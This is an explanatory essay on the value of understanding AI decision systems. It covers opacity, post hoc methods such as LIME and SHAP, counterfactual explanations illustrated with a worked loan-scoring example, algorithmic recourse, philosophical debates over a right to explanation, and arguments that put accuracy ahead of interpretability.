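# Why understanding AI systems matters: autonomy, better decisions, accountability, safety and understanding for its own sake

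## What does it mean to understand an AI system, and how could that be valuable?

Banks, hospitals, employers and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or support decisions about people. Many of these systems use machine learning, which means they derive their own rules from large collections of past cases instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These rules can be so numerous and entangled that even the engineers who built the system cannot say why it produced a particular result. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have responded by calling for systems that people can understand, and a research field, explainable AI (XAI), has emerged to make this possible. Almost everyone in the debate thinks such understanding is worth having, but they disagree sharply about why, as Colaner (2022) observes in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically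 valuable?* Some want it for what it brings, such as better decisions or a check on the powerful, while others think people have a claim to it even when it changes nothing.

When a bank uses such a system to score loan applications and refuses one, at least four people may want to understand what happened. The applicant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. She wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly and what would get her approved next time. The clerk, who works for the system's operator (the bank), has to tell her the decision and may be allowed to override the score, so he wants to know whether to trust it or whether, say, someone mistyped an income. The regulator has no special interest in this applicant but wants to know whether the system disadvantages some group across thousands of cases. The engineer wants to know whether the system works as intended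 and what it would do with applicants unlike any in its data. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws much the same contrast between the questions of system builders and those of decision subjects.

An answer that satisfies one of the four can be useless to another. "A higher income would have got you the loan" is some help to the applicant, but the regulator learns nothing from it about discrimination. A file of the model's millions of numerical settings might interest the engineer, but the clerk wouldn't understand it.

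### Understanding, explanation and opacity

Understanding a system means grasping how or why it behaves as it does, well enough to say what it would do if things were different. In *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, Knoks and Raleigh report a similar account by the philosopher Will Fleisher. On his account, someone understands why a thing is so when she grasps an explanation that contains information about the relevant causal patterns, which means accepting the explanation and being able to use and manipulate that information. An applicant may be able to repeat the words "insufficient credit history", but if she has no idea whether another year of payments would have helped, she understands very little about the decision.

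An explanation is information that one person gives another to help them understand something, but it can fail. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, discuss an online simulator from Credit Karma that lets people choose a change to their finances, such as a new credit card or a foreclosure, and see how it would affect their credit score. If the scoring model is simple, users get a fair sense of how the score works. If the model is complicated, they warn, the tool may do "more to placate than elucidate", because users will settle on the simplest rule that fits the few changes they tried, and will probably treat a handful of factors as decisive and independent of one another when they are neither.

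A system is opaque to someone who cannot grasp how it works, so a system that baffles a loan applicant may be clear to an engineer. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: secrecy, when a company or state deliberately hides its methods; lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or statistical models; and complexity, which comes from how machine learning works and the scale at which it operates. These need different remedies. Disclosure can fix secrecy, and an expert adviser can make up for missing skill. But if a model is complex enough, a bank could publish everything about it and hire excellent statisticians, and still have nobody who can follow it.

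Selbst and Barocas build on this typology by noting that secrecy can cover a system's existence as well as its operation. An applicant who does not know that a model scored her cannot ask about it. They also point out that a model can be perfectly readable and still rest on a statistical relationship that nobody can make sense of. They call such a model "nonintuitive" and treat this as a separate problem from opacity. They think that laws and technical tools have concentrated on making models readable and largely ignored this other problem.

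### What there is to understand

People who ask to understand "the system" may mean quite different things. The narrowest is a single output, such as why one application was rejected. A wider one is the system's general behaviour, such as how the score responds to income, age or postcode. Legal scholars have argued at length about which of these European data protection law requires companies to explain. Understanding one gives surprisingly little insight into the other. Selbst and Barocas point out that people naturally extrapolate from the reason for one decision to similar cases, while a complex model may treat a similar-looking case on a different basis.

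Understanding an AI system can also mean knowing its internal mechanism, which is how it turns an application into a score. An engineer can test a system thoroughly by feeding in applications and recording the scores, and still not know how it calculates them. This may do no harm for years, but it starts to matter when conditions change, because the tests cover only the kinds of case that somebody thought to try.

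Finally, understanding a system can include understanding the human choices behind it. Somebody at the bank chose what the model should predict, which past borrowers it would learn from and how high a score applicants would need. These choices do not appear in the finished model, so someone could know all of its rules without knowing why it has them. The reasons may matter more to the regulator than the rules themselves.

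### Three routes to understanding

The most direct route is a simple model that people can read as it stands, such as a short points table from which the clerk could work out a score by hand. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, commend such models where they are available, but note that a simple model that performs as well as a complex one can be hard to find, and in some cases may not exist. Finding one is especially difficult for text and images. Choosing a readable model may therefore mean accepting lower accuracy, and Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, would rather policymakers faced that trade-off openly.

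Another approach keeps the complex model and adds a post hoc explanation, an account of its output that a second, simpler method produces afterwards. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this for one case at a time. It generates many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that formula, such as those for income and debt, are the explanation. The method's weakness, as Babic and colleagues explain, is that a straight line cannot follow a curve everywhere, so the formula that fits one applicant will not fit the next.

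SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors. Babic and colleagues illustrate the method with a shared taxi. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, it costs $15 and adding Alice costs another $5. Averaging over the two orders gives Alice a fair share of (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and Bob (15 + 10)/2 = $12.50, which add up to the $20 fare. SHAP treats the facts on the application as the passengers and the model's prediction as the fare. Thirty facts have more than a billion combinations, so in practice SHAP approximates the shares.

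Philosophers disagree about whether such approximations give anyone real understanding, and Knoks and Raleigh set out the range of views. Andrés Páez is hopeful, and compares a post hoc explanation to an engineer's Newtonian account of why a bridge collapsed, which is strictly false but still illuminating. Juan Durán compares it to Ptolemy's account of why planets seem to move backwards, which fits the observations but explains nothing. Knoks and Raleigh see no reason in principle why a simplified account could not give some genuine understanding, but they consider AI a hard case. An economist who simplifies an economy chooses what to leave out and can judge how much it matters. Nobody has enough independent understanding of a large neural network (a model built from many layers of simple calculating units) to do the same, so nobody knows what the simplification has left out. This seems a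 good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever offers the explanation.

Interpretability research takes a third route and studies the internal workings of the complex model directly. Researchers record the activity inside a neural network, look for parts that correspond to recognisable concepts or steps, and then alter those parts to see whether the behaviour changes as they predicted. The term can be confusing because Babic and colleagues use "interpretability" for simple, readable models, while researchers who probe large networks use it for their own work.

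### Kinds of value

Something has instrumental value when it is good because of what it leads to. An explanation has this kind of value if it prompts the applicant to correct an error in her credit file and the bank then lends to her. Something has intrinsic value when it is good for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the idea through a series of questions about why it is good to help people in need. One answer is that it is good for their needs to be satisfied, perhaps because that brings them pleasure. Eventually the answers end at something whose goodness doesn't derive from anything else. Hedonists think only pleasure is good in this way, but the philosopher William Frankena's much longer list includes understanding, along with knowledge and wisdom.

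Constitutive value, the value a thing has as part of some larger good, lies between these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives the example of a latte, which may cause someone pleasure. Her pleasure, in turn, may be what her happiness consists in, rather than a cause of it. This distinction matters for AI systems, although according to the entry it is not very important for many purposes. If understanding is only a means to the applicant's control over her own life, anything else that delivers the same control will do just as well, such as a bank that reliably finds and corrects its own mistakes. But if knowing how others decide about her is part of controlling her life, no substitute will do, because without that knowledge she lacks some of the control.

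The phrase "for its own sake" is also easily confused with "in itself". Christine Korsgaard's *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, first published in 1983, separates them. One distinction is between ends and means: people value some things for their own sakes and others for the sake of something else. The other is between things whose goodness comes from their own nature and things whose goodness comes from their relation to something else. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen note in *A Distinction in Value* that the traditional view treats these as the same distinction, but the examples for separating them are persuasive. The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake, though nobody could discover that value by examining the pen.

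Like the pen, the applicant's understanding could be worth having as an end, but only because this model governs something in her life. Understanding the scoring formula of a long-closed bank would not be worth the same to her. So even if knowledge of a lending formula has no worth "in itself", it may still be worth having for more than its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy keeps the traditional word "intrinsic" for value for its own sake and leaves open where that value comes from, which is the most convenient usage here too.

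### Holding the outcomes equal

We can test whether understanding matters apart from its results by comparing two cases with the same results. Two banks each rightly refuse an applicant, and the two women go on to lead equally good and contented lives. Only the first woman understands why her bank refused her. Is the second case missing anything of value?

This equal-outcomes comparison comes from a thought experiment by G. E. Moore, who asked early in the twentieth century which things would be good if they existed in complete isolation. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, distinguishes a strict version of this test from a looser one. In the strict version, we judge whether a universe containing only the state in question would be good. In the looser version, we judge how much of the world's goodness belongs to that state, whatever the state depends on. The strict version suits understanding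 badly, because a universe that contains someone's grasp of a lending model but no banks or loans is hard to picture, let alone judge. Comparing two applicants avoids this difficulty because banks and loans exist in both cases.

If the second case really is worse, then understanding is valuable for more than its results. But this conclusion requires equal outcomes, which are hard to arrange even in imagination. Any distress at not knowing is an outcome, so the comparison has to remove it. The comparison also has to equalise the two women's opportunities, including those that make no difference to what actually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that lending your home to a struggling artist may be good because of the opportunity it provides, even if the artist squanders it. Similarly, the applicant who understands could have caught a mistake had there been one. Someone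 who feels that the other applicant lacks something may be responding to the loss of that safeguard, which is not an intrinsic value.

Even then, the comparison does not show what the second woman is missing. She would lose something if understanding were good for its own sake, but also if it were part of autonomy. Or her life may be no worse, and her bank may have failed to treat her as it should. That would be closer to Immanuel Kant's concern with the dignity of persons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets as a view about how to behave towards rational beings, not about how much good the world contains.

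A verdict on one pair of cases also does not carry over to others. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He thought, for example, that the awareness of a beautiful object is far more valuable than the awareness and the object taken separately. Understanding might likewise add a great deal of value to a loan refusal and none to the sorting of junk mail.

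### Three reasons for wanting an explanation

Selbst and Barocas reviewed the reasons that scholars, technologists and policymakers give for opening the "black box", a system whose inputs and outputs are visible and whose workings are not. They found three. (They set aside a fourth, due process and the rule of law, because it concerns governments and their subject is private companies.)

Respect for persons is the reason closest to intrinsic or constitutive value. Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial* illustrates the concern with a faceless bureaucracy that makes momentous decisions without any input or understanding from the people it affects. Colaner makes a related case for intrinsic value, arguing that unexplainable systems can be dehumanising. Jongepier and Keymolen (2022), in *Explanation and agency*, argue that machines create no special right to explanation, because people have a general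 moral right to one when choices they do not understand significantly affect them, whether or not a machine makes those choices. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has inherent value, but object that this value is hard to measure or compare with others, does not automatically outrank accuracy or fairness, and gives little guidance on which type of explanation to provide.

People also want explanations for an instrumental reason, which is to be able to act on them. American credit law already reflects this by requiring lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. Selbst and Barocas think this aim is worthwhile but rather limited, because it teaches people to do better under the existing rules, takes those rules for granted, and shifts responsibility for bad results from the people who design the system to the people who live with it.

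The remaining reason is that an explanation lets people evaluate the basis of a decision. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that people who can interpret a model may still disagree about whether its use is justified, but without that ability they can't even have the conversation. In a well-known example, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME, a method for explaining predictions, to a model that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They found that the model relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background, which anyone can see is a bad way to tell the animals apart.

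Selbst and Barocas are less impressed by the example than most. They argue that it works because snow is easy to recognise, is obviously not part of being a wolf, and fits a familiar story about where wolves live. The story does not have to be true. While writing their article, the two disagreed about which animals had been in the snow and had to look it up, and the opposite error would have sounded just as convincing. People rely on intuition to get from a description of the model to a judgement of it, and intuition fails when a pattern is merely strange. Kim cites a study in which employees who had installed a web browser that did not come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. That could be a sign of character, a coincidence, or a stand-in for something an employer may not lawfully consider, and we could read the whole model and still not know which. For such cases, Selbst and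 Barocas recommend looking at the people who built the model and asking for a record of what they set out to predict, which alternatives they tried and dropped, and what constraints they worked under.

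## Does knowing why a decision was made help people run their own lives?

A rejected applicant who knows the reasons can try to address them. Selbst and Barocas considered helping people do this a worthwhile but limited aim for explanation. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives it much more weight in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), arguing that people who live under powerful institutions have a moral right to explanations because they cannot look after their own interests without them. Her argument applies to human bureaucracies, such as welfare offices, as well as to algorithms.

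### Vredenburgh's argument

Vredenburgh uses the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of rights, in which a right limits decision-makers' discretion. To show that people have a right to explanation, she has to identify an important and widespread interest, show that something threatens it, and show that explanations protect it better than the alternatives would. She also has to show that the burden is tolerable, meaning that nobody affected could reasonably reject the arrangement that imposes it.

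The interest is in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which means people being able to tell decision-makers what they want and care about, and to pursue it under an institution's rules. Part of this is having a say in what the rules are. American agencies publish their reasons for a proposed rule before inviting comments, because people can hardly comment usefully on a rule if they don't know what it is for. Once rules exist, people need to know what they reward so that they can plan. If a job requires a qualification, for example, they may have to start on it years earlier. They also need to be able to spot mistakes or unfair treatment and get them put right. Without this, they would have little reason to spend years qualifying for something, because an error could wipe out the effort.

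Vredenburgh applies this demand only to institutions that are hierarchical, meaning that some people in them hold authority over others, and non-voluntary, not to everyone whose choices affect people. Non-voluntary institutions include courts and welfare offices, but also private bodies that distribute things people can't reasonably do without. She argues that such institutions are fair and legitimate only if they allow informed self-advocacy. Most people already accept this about punishment, since they think a state may not punish someone who had no chance to conform to its rules.

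Opaque decisions threaten people's ability to run their own lives. In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced IMPACT, a complex, proprietary model for rating teachers, to improve its schools. Teachers lost their jobs partly because of their ratings and could find nobody to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

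The claim that people need explanations is the least obvious step, since evidence that something has gone wrong might be enough. Vredenburgh tests it on the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for a series of low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer rejected him. Each had used a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Behm never received an explanation, but what his friend told him was enough to start the process.

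Vredenburgh answers by imagining other Kyles whose fathers are not lawyers. Most of them would not have acted on the same evidence, because a layperson often can't tell that a criterion is objectionable. Some employers, for example, use credit scores to judge whether candidates are trustworthy. A candidate who learns that she was rejected for her credit score probably won't know why the employer looked at it, or that it is doubtful evidence of trustworthiness. To contest the decision, she needs to know why the employer thinks the criterion is a good one, which Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise hold that people need transparency about a decision's rationale, as well as about the system, to contest it. Vredenburgh thinks planning instead requires a causal explanation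 of what the rules are and what generally leads people to meet them.

Good explanations are also hard to provide. One simple enough for the applicant to understand may omit what matters, while an accurate one may be too detailed for her to follow. The bank could tailor an explanation to each person, but it would have to collect a lot of information and document every decision in detail. Vredenburgh therefore asks only for a high-level description of the rules that connect inputs to outputs, along with free expert help in using it. Her best example is the Australian government's system for detecting welfare overpayments, which averaged a person's yearly income across fortnights. This made seasonal workers appear to have been earning in fortnights when they had earned little or nothing, and many received mistaken debt notices. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct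 the notices without a detailed account of their own case.

The free experts matter because people tend not to use a right they must exercise for themselves. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) warned that a right to explanation would put a heavy burden on ordinary users, very few of whom had ever exercised their existing right to request their data. Vredenburgh's model is the welfare caseworker, who can tell a claimant which form she forgot to sign. Vredenburgh argues that such experts needn't cost much, since they mostly have to know how the institution works and can spot patterns across many clients. Her argument about cost is the weakest part of her case. She cites existing laws that require reasons, which suggest that decision-makers can afford to state them, but these laws don't show who would pay for an adviser for everyone who fails a credit check.

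### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argue that an explanation can help someone act even if she understands nothing of the model's internal logic. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that her income was £30,000 and that she would have got the loan with £45,000. Wachter and her colleagues hoped such statements would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time. They wrote while lawyers were disputing whether European data protection law contained a right to explanation, a question the EU's Court of Justice settled in 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

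To find such a statement, a program searches for the smallest change to the application that would produce the desired score. Wachter and colleagues express this as finding the altered application x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ, of: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the score the model would give x′, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d measures how far apart the two applications are. The squared term is zero when f(x′) equals y′ and grows as they move apart, and λ sets how much weight that term gets. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until the score is close enough to y′. The distance term keeps the changes to the application as small as possible.

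"As little as possible" needs a common scale, because a pound of income and a missed payment are not comparable. For each feature k, the researchers divide the change by the median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much people typically differ on that feature, and then add up the results:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change to a feature therefore counts as small if people vary a lot on that feature. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce answers that change only one or two features, so they are easy to put in a letter.

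The researchers tried this on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what would have to be different for each of five students to get an average prediction. One Black student would have needed an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28, and to be white. She could not change her race, but the result was good evidence that the model's prediction depended on it. None of the white students' counterfactuals involved a change of race, even though the same model had scored them, so a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show an applicant that race played no part.

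### One application, three explanations

An invented example shows how much depends on which counterfactual the bank chooses. Suppose that it approves a loan at a score of 2.0 and calculates the score as

0.04 × income in thousands − 0.5 × missed payments + 0.1 × years in current job

An applicant earns £40,000, has one missed payment on file and has been in her job for four years. Her score is 1.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.5, half a point too low. The table lists three changes that would each have made up the difference, and gives the distance of each change in two towns that differ only in how much incomes vary. The MAD of income is £10,000 in the first town and £15,000 in the second. In both towns, the MAD is one for missed payments and four for years in the job.

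| Change | Gain in score | Distance, first town | Distance, second town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of £52,500 instead of £40,000 | 0.04 × 12.5 = 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| No missed payment instead of one | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nine years in the job instead of four | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

If the bank reports only the closest counterfactual, it will tell an applicant in the first town about her missed payment and one in the second town that she should earn more. The two women have identical files and the bank scores them by the same formula, so the explanations differ only because their neighbours have different incomes.

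Now suppose the applicant paid on time and somebody recorded the payment as missed by mistake. Her true score is 2.0, so the bank should have approved the loan. Of the three explanations, only the one about the missed payment would help her discover the mistake. The other two describe the formula accurately, but if she acted on them, she would spend years working towards a loan she already qualified for.

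Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals, and they see checking for inaccurate data as one of the main uses of the method. The bank can easily give three counterfactuals when it has three facts on file, but a real file may contain hundreds. The formula would help this applicant more than any single counterfactual, because if she knew that the bank deducts half a point for each missed payment, she would want to know how many it had on record. This is a point in favour of Vredenburgh, who wants people to know the rules and distinguishes her proposal from counterfactuals of this kind. But the applicant also has to see her own data, or she will assume that the bank has recorded no missed payments and look elsewhere for the reason.

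The statement about income can mislead an applicant who uses it to plan. It holds only if everything else stays the same, but she may well have to change employers to earn £52,500, which would reset her years in the job to zero. Her new score would be 2.1 − 0.5 + 0 = 1.6, and the bank would reject her again. She would need £62,500 in the new job to qualify. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats the features as independent. They rightly defend this as a sensible way to look for errors in data, and they think it is too much to ask a bank to build an accurate causal model and convey it to the public. But an applicant deciding whether to change jobs most needs to know about the connection between income and years in the job, which the method leaves out.

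### Recourse and long-term plans

People usually want a loan as a step in a larger plan. In an example from *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse* (Venkatasubramanian and Alfano, 2020), someone needs a loan to buy a car, the car to drive to a well-paid job, and the job to take care of a family. If the lender refuses, the whole plan is at risk. Starting such a plan makes sense only if the person has some way to recover when a step fails. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano call this recourse, which they define as a dependable ability to get unfavourable decisions reversed and the knowledge that one has it.

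Venkatasubramanian and Alfano draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on goods that hold up when circumstances change. A friend favours you now and would still do so if things went badly, and people value friendship partly because they can count on this. Recourse similarly benefits even people whom no bank ever refuses, because they can plan without fearing that one bad decision will ruin them. An equal-outcomes comparison therefore has to give both applicants recourse, even if neither ever uses it.

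The paper also distinguishes recourse in the narrow sense from appeal. The applicant needs to know what she could change if the bank's data are right, but she needs to appeal if they are wrong, as with the clerical error. Since the bank usually can't tell which applies, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest that the rejection letter cover both. It would list the changes that would lead to approval, tell her how to appeal if her record should already show them, and otherwise give her a deadline for making them.

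The date matters because models change. A student might retake classes for a year to reach the grade average that a department requires, only to find that the department has raised it. The paper proposes that institutions honour the original terms until they expire, or apply whichever version of the rules is more lenient, as European criminal law does when a statute changes. It also warns against advice that is correct but too burdensome to follow, because applicants may blame themselves for failing at something nobody could reasonably expect of them. The institution should instead tell them plainly that recourse is probably not feasible. If it has to say this often, the cause is probably a wider problem rather than the applicants themselves.

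Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, argue that recourse is a recommendation problem and not an explanation problem. If a bank promised to approve anyone who paid off a certain card by March, a customer could act on that without knowing why the card mattered. For a single decision under stable conditions, this seems right. But the woman who takes a new job at £52,500 follows good advice and is rejected again, and only someone who knows how the score treats job changes could have warned her. Unless an adviser is available to answer every new question, people need some understanding of the rules to adapt when their lives don't go as the advice assumed.

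### When there is nothing left to do

In *What we informationally owe each other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that people can have a claim to an explanation even when it comes too late to be of practical use. They illustrate this with two Americans who suffered from faulty background checks.

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost the chance of a job at the Red Cross because a screening company, ChoicePoint, had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who had faced a drug charge. She found at least ten other companies with inaccurate reports about her. Knowing the cause did not get her the job, but she knew what she had to disprove. Carmen Arroyo had less information about the decision against her son Mikhail. An accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself, and she wanted him to move into her apartment. Her building's manager screened him with CrimSAFE,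 an automated product, which reported that his criminal record disqualified him. The report gave no charge, date or outcome, so neither the manager nor Arroyo knew what he had supposedly done. He had never been convicted of a crime. Arroyo learned the reason only after the manager had turned him away.

Rubel and colleagues say that Taylor needed information for practical agency, the ability to act on her plans and values. Arroyo also lacked what they call cognitive agency, control over what to believe about her own life and how to interpret it. The philosopher Thomas Hill argued that a benevolent lie can be an affront to a person's autonomy even if it changes nothing she does, because it prevents her from understanding her own situation. Rubel and colleagues extend this argument to withholding important facts, which they say can do the same.

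A claim based on practical agency holds only if the system has restricted someone's options in an important part of her life and the information would help her correct or soften the effects. A claim based on cognitive agency requires only that the decision concern an important part of her life, but it is usually easier to satisfy. Arroyo needed to know that an automated check was behind the refusal, which facts had counted, and that nobody had considered her son's condition, but she did not need the software's code. Stronger considerations, such as a company's legitimate secrets, can override both kinds of claim.

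Information that nobody can act on might be valuable only as a means. It could bring relief, stop someone from blaming herself, or lead her to other families with the same complaint. If those benefits were all that mattered, a good counsellor could supply some of them without giving her any facts. Rubel and colleagues must mean more, since a benevolent lie is objectionable even when it comforts. On their view, running one's own life includes judging what happens in it by one's own values, and people can't judge what others have hidden from them. Understanding would then be part of autonomy itself, and nothing else could replace it.

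Arroyo's case can't establish this by itself, because the refusal was unjust and did terrible harm, and either fact could explain the feeling that someone owed her an answer. A better test is an applicant whom the bank rightly refused, who has since lost the house she wanted and will never borrow again. If she would be equally content whether or not she learned the reason, learning it would still give her a truer picture of her past, but it is hard to name anything more she would control. Whether this would make her more autonomous depends on whether autonomy includes interpreting one's life as well as directing it. People who think it includes only choices and plans can still value her knowledge for its own sake, but not as a gain in autonomy.

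### Does this add up to a general right?

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases, most kinds of explanation of a decision do not help people run their own lives. They examine a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained, a right based on public reason (roughly, the idea that people with power must justify it in terms everyone can accept), and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They conclude that such a right is superfluous, impossible to fulfil, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support something as weighty as a right.

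If the bank regularly checked its payment records against its customers' records, it could correct the clerical error before the applicant applied. This would also protect people who never read their letters. Vredenburgh has to take this objection seriously, because on her own account a right must protect the interest better than the alternatives do.

But people can have a right even if few of them will need it. Every convicted defendant can have a right of appeal, for example, because nobody can tell beforehand which few will need one. Whether applicants should have a right to an explanation depends on how many serious mistakes would get past the bank's checks, and how much of a burden it would be to give everyone the means to find them. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano note that large datasets almost always contain errors, but that doesn't settle how many of those errors change a decision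 or how many could be found only through an explanation. Even an applicant whose record has no errors needs to know what the bank is looking for so that she can plan. The bank could tell her by publishing its rules, but that is a large part of what Vredenburgh is asking for.

Karlan and Kugelberg also complain that defenders of the right demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable areas of science policy. A health ministry may base a vaccination schedule on statistics that few parents could follow, and hardly anyone thinks each parent has a right to a personal explanation of them. This criticism is fair to anyone who objects to algorithms as such, but it has less force against Vredenburgh, who makes the same demands of human officials and ties them to high-stakes decisions in institutions that people cannot avoid.

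Cordasco and Véliz (2026), in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, challenge the link between explanation and self-advocacy. An explanation helps people advocate for themselves only if it is reliable, meaning that it reflects the real basis of the decision, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They argue that both requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and cannot set them in advance.

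Casting a play is a decision of this sort. A director may realise what a part needs only when an unexpected actor reads it. If she has to state criteria beforehand that a rejected actor could check, she must ignore what she learns in the audition and will cast the play less well. If she chooses freely and then finds a checkable reason, that reason may not be the real one. Cordasco and Véliz see a similar problem in AI. If a bank's model finds patterns that nobody specified, the bank could have to choose between restricting the model to criteria it can state and offering a tidy account that may be false. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy is not enough by itself to justify a general right to an explanation. Where people are owed a full explanation, it is because of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge's *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should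 Exist* had already defended a right based on trust.

One possible reply is that many of the decisions Vredenburgh cares about are not open-ended, or shouldn't be. Benefit entitlements and criminal sentences, for example, ought to depend on written criteria. The objection leaves a right to explanation intact for these decisions, though the right would no longer be general. Lending is a harder case because, although the invented formula above has fixed criteria, a bank that lets a model learn from past borrowers discovers its criteria as it goes.

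In such cases, Vredenburgh would let the bank keep its complex model and explain it with simpler rules that are only approximately true. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) approves of this as a practical compromise. It preserves accuracy but sacrifices the reliability that Cordasco and Véliz require, and an applicant whose case the simple rules misdescribe will plan around false information. Vredenburgh tolerates this more readily when an institution hands out benefits. When the stakes are high and the institution distributes harms or entitlements, she would forbid an opaque procedure that leaves people no chance to learn how to comply. In effect, she sometimes accepts less accurate decisions so that people can advocate for themselves.

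Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, hopes to avoid that loss by changing what the AI system does. He advises against uses in which it largely replaces the decision-maker and leaves a human to check its outputs. In other roles, he argues, even an opaque system can support high-risk decisions that people can still explain. For example, a loan officer might use a score to choose which files to examine closely, then decide each one on grounds he can state to the applicant. This works only if those grounds determine his decision. If the officer almost always agrees with the score, an applicant who plans around his stated reasons is relying on another post hoc explanation.

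## Does anyone need to understand a system that is accurate?

If an opaque AI system calculates chemotherapy doses more accurately than a doctor does, a cancer patient would probably prefer the system's dose to a wrong one that her doctor can explain. Several philosophers argue more generally that people who care about results should ask how accurate an AI system is and worry much less about whether anyone understands it.

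### The case for putting accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London makes this argument about medicine, where doctors have often used effective treatments long before anyone understood them. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises people's moods. Convincing theories have also done great harm. Surgeons removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, believing this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. London concludes that doctors should put careful testing ahead of explanation when they know little about underlying causes. Less accurate models lead to missed diagnoses and needless tests, so he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". *The Allure of Simplicity* describes this as an argument from consistency,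 meaning that machine learning models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

A model that answers one question accurately can be dangerous when someone uses it to answer another. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than average. Asthmatics in the records it had learned from did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra care kept them alive. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

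London argues instead that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that nobody should use it for any other purpose without first testing it for that purpose. This seems right, but someone has to notice that the purpose has changed. More records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatics did well in those too. A trial might have exposed it, at some risk to the patients. Anyone who could read the model would have seen that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death.

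Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the accuracy-first view with a theory of knowledge they call computational reliabilism. On this theory, medical staff have good reason to believe a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing the outputs with known solutions and experimental data, checking that they don't depend on quirks of the model, the track record of similar methods, and expert judgement. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on a technical test but would still fail this standard, because experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

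Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem. A doctor who cannot check an opaque system is no better able to check a second program that produces a post hoc explanation of it. This is a strong objection to LIME and SHAP, but not to a model that people can read directly.

They think a system's reliability justifies believing its result but not acting on it. Suppose a system detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and put safety first. The doctor therefore still has to discuss the options with the family, even if she can't explain the algorithm.

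In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan questions whether there is an important "black box problem" at all. She treats interpretability as a means to other ends, which people can often achieve without it. As Buijsman summarises her argument, a decision-maker who wants justification can get it from the system's reliability. A regulator worried about discrimination can compare outcomes across groups, and developers can correct biases without explaining the model. A doctor who disagrees with an output and wonders how to combine it with her own judgement needs to know only which factors the system used.

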